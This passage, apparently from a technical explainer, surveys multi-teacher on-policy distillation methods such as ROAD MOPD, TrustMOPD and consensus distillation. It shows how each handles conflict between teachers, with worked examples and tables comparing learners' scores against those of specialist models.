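Tian and colleagues looked for conflict between the updates that different teachers' scores imply for the learner's parameters. Two updates conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step that improves the match with one teacher then worsens the match with the other. Conflict affected many more of the network's layers when medicine was one of the fields, and it increased later in training.

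The ROAD MOPD method has a teacher from another field score the same answer. It gives more weight to tokens where both teachers have moved in the same direction from the learner's starting model, and less to tokens where they have moved in opposite directions. It also removes the part of the routed teacher's update that conflicts with the other teacher's. For example, if the routed teacher's update is (3, 1) and the other teacher's is (−1, 1), their dot product is −2, and changing the routed update to (2, 2) brings it to zero. A lower limit on the update's length keeps this correction from erasing most of the routed teacher's update.

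ROAD MOPD raised the medical score to 48.2 alongside math and to 47.8 alongside code. Token weighting alone raised it to 48.1 and 46.9, so disagreement about individual tokens probably mattered here.

The researchers also tried Open-MOPD, which balances the fields, so we can check whether unequal training could explain the damage. It raised the medical score to 47.3 when the learner trained on medicine and code, and to about 44.5 when it trained on medicine and math. But when the learner trained on all three fields, Open-MOPD's medical score was 38.8, worse than the 41.0 from plain routing. It didn't help a smaller learner's medical score either. Balancing the fields solved only part of the problem, and only in some settings.

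The teachers' origins may matter too. All three of Gao and colleagues' teachers started from the learner's own checkpoint, while Tian and colleagues' medical teacher came from an 8-billion-parameter model, twice the size of the learner. Differences between base models, the problem Xu and colleagues corrected, could therefore explain some of the apparent clash between medicine and math.

Game-playing models provide a clearer case of opposing actions. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a learner that sees only screenshots and instructions, using teacher programs that could read each game's internal state. In NS-Shaft, the player steers toward nearby platforms to land on them, but in Cubefield the player steers away from nearby blocks, so similar-looking screenshots can call for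 opposite controls.

The programs can't play each other's games, so the researchers trained a screenshot-based specialist for each game and tested it on all of them. Teachers whose specialists predicted the correct actions poorly received less weight. With an average weight of 1, NS-Shaft received 2.00 and Cubefield 0.26. The learner then played two games it had never seen:

| Teacher weights | GeoDash successes | Doodle Jump successes |
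|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Conflict-aware | 26 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

These are large gains, but conflict may not explain all of them. The weights also reduce the influence of specialists that predict their own game poorly. The Breakout specialist, for example, had a much higher prediction error on Breakout than on either of the other games. Some of the gains could come from relying less on a teacher whose actions are hard to infer from screenshots.

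### Are these the same kind of conflict?

The studies measure different things:

| Study | What counts as conflict | How often, or at what cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Teachers give very different probabilities to the same token | 0.62 percent of tokens |
| Tian and colleagues | Teachers' updates push the same parameters in opposing directions | Medical score up to 8.5 points lower than with one teacher |
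| Yi and colleagues | Teachers choose opposite actions in similar-looking states | 16 to 19 fewer successes in 30 with equal weights |

Teachers' updates conflict more often when the teachers disagree more about tokens, but they can conflict even when the teachers nearly agree on every token. Tian and colleagues sorted batches of answers into five groups by how much the teachers disagreed about tokens. In medicine, updates conflicted in 46 percent of batches in the group with the least disagreement and 76 percent in the group with the most. In math, the figures were 24 and 40 percent.

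Clashing updates don't always do damage either. They show how two teachers would change the learner on one batch of text, but they don't measure how much skill it will lose in another field. Gao and colleagues found that teachers trained from the same checkpoint rarely gave very different probabilities to the tokens the learner wrote, and that removing or averaging those scores didn't help. This doesn't rule out harmful conflict between less closely related teachers.

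The games resemble the earlier case of a driver who hears a horn that the learner can't, because the programs have information about the game that a screenshot may not show. Comparing token probabilities on the same text would miss this kind of conflict, because no two of these programs ever act in the same state.

### TrustMOPD: weighting teachers by how much training changed them

Routing needs a label that identifies the right teacher, and some questions have no single right teacher. Sun and colleagues' TrustMOPD weights the teachers at every token without using labels. It assumes that a specialist is most useful where its training changed its predictions most.

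TrustMOPD compares each teacher with the model from which all the teachers started. For every possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the starting model's. It subtracts the average of these numbers and calculates the length of the resulting vector, ρₖ. Because some teachers change more than others everywhere, it divides ρₖ by that teacher's usual value μₖ. The weight of teacher k is then

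wₖ = (ρₖ/μₖ)^γ / Σⱼ (ρⱼ/μⱼ)^γ.

By default γ is 7, which strongly favors the highest score. Suppose the three teachers have these values at one token:

| Teacher | Change here, ρ | Usual change, μ | ρ/μ | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 3.2 | 1.25 | 79.8 |
| Code | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| Instruction following | 2 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 3.5 |

Without the division by μ, the code teacher would get 94 percent of the weight just because it changes more everywhere.

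Even a small weight can matter when the method multiplies distributions. In the example with "Let", "First" and "def", weights of 80 percent for the math teacher and 20 percent for the code teacher produce a target of 35 percent for "Let" and 62 percent for "First". The code teacher's small weight is enough to put the math teacher's top choice, "Let", below "First", so following one teacher closely requires giving that teacher nearly all the weight.

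Sun and colleagues tested TrustMOPD with the Open-MOPD teachers. On questions that each belonged to one field, the average scores across math, code and instruction following were:

| Method | Score | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner before distillation | 24.89 | 0 |
| Code teacher for every question | 27.79 | 51.5 |
| All teachers with equal weight | 27.95 | 54.4 |
| TrustMOPD | 30.04 | 91.5 |
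| Routing by correct labels | 30.18 | 94.0 |
| Each specialist in its own field | 30.52 | 100 |

Equal weighting did barely better than using the code teacher for everything, and routing beat equal weighting by 2.23 points. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviations across the five training runs were 0.59 for equal weighting and 0.25 for routing. Random weights did about as well as equal ones.

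TrustMOPD nearly matched routing, largely because it usually favored the same teacher. It gave the correct specialist the largest average weight in 91 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the field. On these questions, using one fixed set of weights for each answer lowered the score by only 0.05 points.

Changing weights within an answer was more useful when most training questions combined two skills. On that dataset, TrustMOPD scored 30.41 and closed 98.0 percent of the gap, compared with 54.5 percent for the best other method without labels. Keeping the weights fixed within each answer lowered the score by 0.92 points. In one example, the math teacher had the most weight during the arithmetic, and the instruction-following teacher had the most during the closing explanation and formatting. Sun and colleagues didn't test routing on this dataset, because a question that combines two skills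 has no single correct label.

A large change shows that training affected a teacher's predictions, but not that it improved them, so a badly trained specialist could also receive a high weight. The measure still worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Using the teacher's confidence instead lowered the score by at least 1.48 points on each dataset. The measure also requires the teachers to share a starting model, which rules out many combinations of publicly available specialists.

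### Consensus distillation: letting other teachers block an update

Lin and colleagues' consensus distillation keeps a main teacher for each question but lets the others veto its advice. It replaces the usual reward with +1, −1 or 0:

- If every teacher gives the token a higher probability than the learner does, the reward is +1. If every teacher gives it a lower one, the reward is −1.
- If the teachers are split, the main teacher decides, unless another teacher strongly objects. Then the reward is 0.

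A strong objection means that the other teacher's log-probability differs from the learner's by at least ε in the opposite direction. With the default ε of 0.8, that is a factor of about 2.2. Suppose the learner gives a token 20 percent on a math question:

| Math teacher (%) | Code teacher (%) | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | +1 | Both are above the learner |
| 40 | 15 | +1 | The code teacher objects only mildly |
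| 40 | 5 | 0 | The code teacher objects strongly |
| 10 | 25 | −1 | The code teacher objects only mildly |

This differs from voting by low-temperature sampling, because the other teachers can block the main teacher but never overrule it.

Consensus distillation beat ordinary routing on all nine math and code tests. The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the score rose from 27.9 to 32.9. When Lin and colleagues set ε to zero, so that even slight disagreement among the teachers blocked the update, the method did no better than routing, and more than 90 percent of tokens eventually received no reward.

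The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the veto, because ordinary routing used log-ratio rewards instead of +1 and −1. With a very large ε, the method would ignore every objection and follow the main teacher's direction. Lin and colleagues report results only for ε = 0 and ε = 0.8, so the benefit of consulting the other teachers remains uncertain.

### Does the learner beat each specialist in its own field?

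None of these learners beat every specialist in its own field. The table gives the learner's score followed by the specialist's, averaged over the tests in each field:

| Method | Math | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 22.4 vs. 24.2 | 21.7 vs. 21.7 | 49.6 vs. 51.1 |
| TrustMOPD, single-skill questions | 21.9 vs. 22.5 | 20.7 vs. 21.3 | 47.6 vs. 47.7 |
| TrustMOPD, mixed questions | 22.9 vs. 22.5 | 20.7 vs. 21.3 | 47.6 vs. 47.7 |
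| Consensus distillation | 65.4 vs. 66.0 | 58.3 vs. 60.9 | not tested |

The scores aren't comparable between methods, because the models and some of the tests differ. TrustMOPD's lead in math on mixed questions is 0.4 points, well within its standard deviation of 1.4 across training runs. Consensus distillation beat the math specialist on only one of six math tests, by 61.3 to 61.2.

Kuaishou's learner came closest. It beat the perception specialist by 62.9 to 61.6 and was slightly behind the other five, averaging 73.57 compared with the specialists' 73.67. Before a final round of training aimed at general reasoning, it had led in three fields, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. That round raised its overall average but eliminated two of those leads. A learner made by merging the models' parameters also beat the business-understanding specialist, by 83.1 to 81.3, so distillation isn't always necessary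 to beat a specialist in one field.

Learners compare much better with any single teacher when tested on questions from all fields. TrustMOPD's learner averaged 30.41 on mixed questions, while the best teacher averaged 27.84, because each specialist is weaker outside its own field. State-wise selection should produce this kind of gain when experts have complementary strengths, even if the learner never outperforms the best specialist on any task.

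Two of the other studies use different comparisons. ROAD MOPD's learner, trained on math, code and medicine together, outscored three separate learners that each had one teacher. This suggests that training in one field can improve results in another, but a learner with one teacher can be weaker than that teacher, so the result doesn't show that the joint learner beat the teachers. Yi and colleagues' learner beat every game specialist on the two new games, neither of which was any specialist's own game.

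Ordinary distillation does little to push a learner past its teacher, because the reward disappears when their probabilities match. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead contrasts a strong teacher with a weak one in the same field. Training makes a token more likely if the strong teacher gives it a probability of 40 percent, the learner 20 and the weak teacher 5, and less likely if the order is reversed.

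With 16 attempts per problem, the learner solved 134 of 173 competition math problems at least once, while the strong teacher solved 131. But on Omni-Math, another math test, the learner scored 23.8 percent and the strong teacher 28.2. The best evidence that the learner can outperform both teachers comes from instruction following with Llama models, where it scored 21.7 percent, the strong teacher 18.7 and the weak one 11.7. Copying only the strong teacher gave at most 19.4 percent, so the contrast with the weak teacher seems to have helped.
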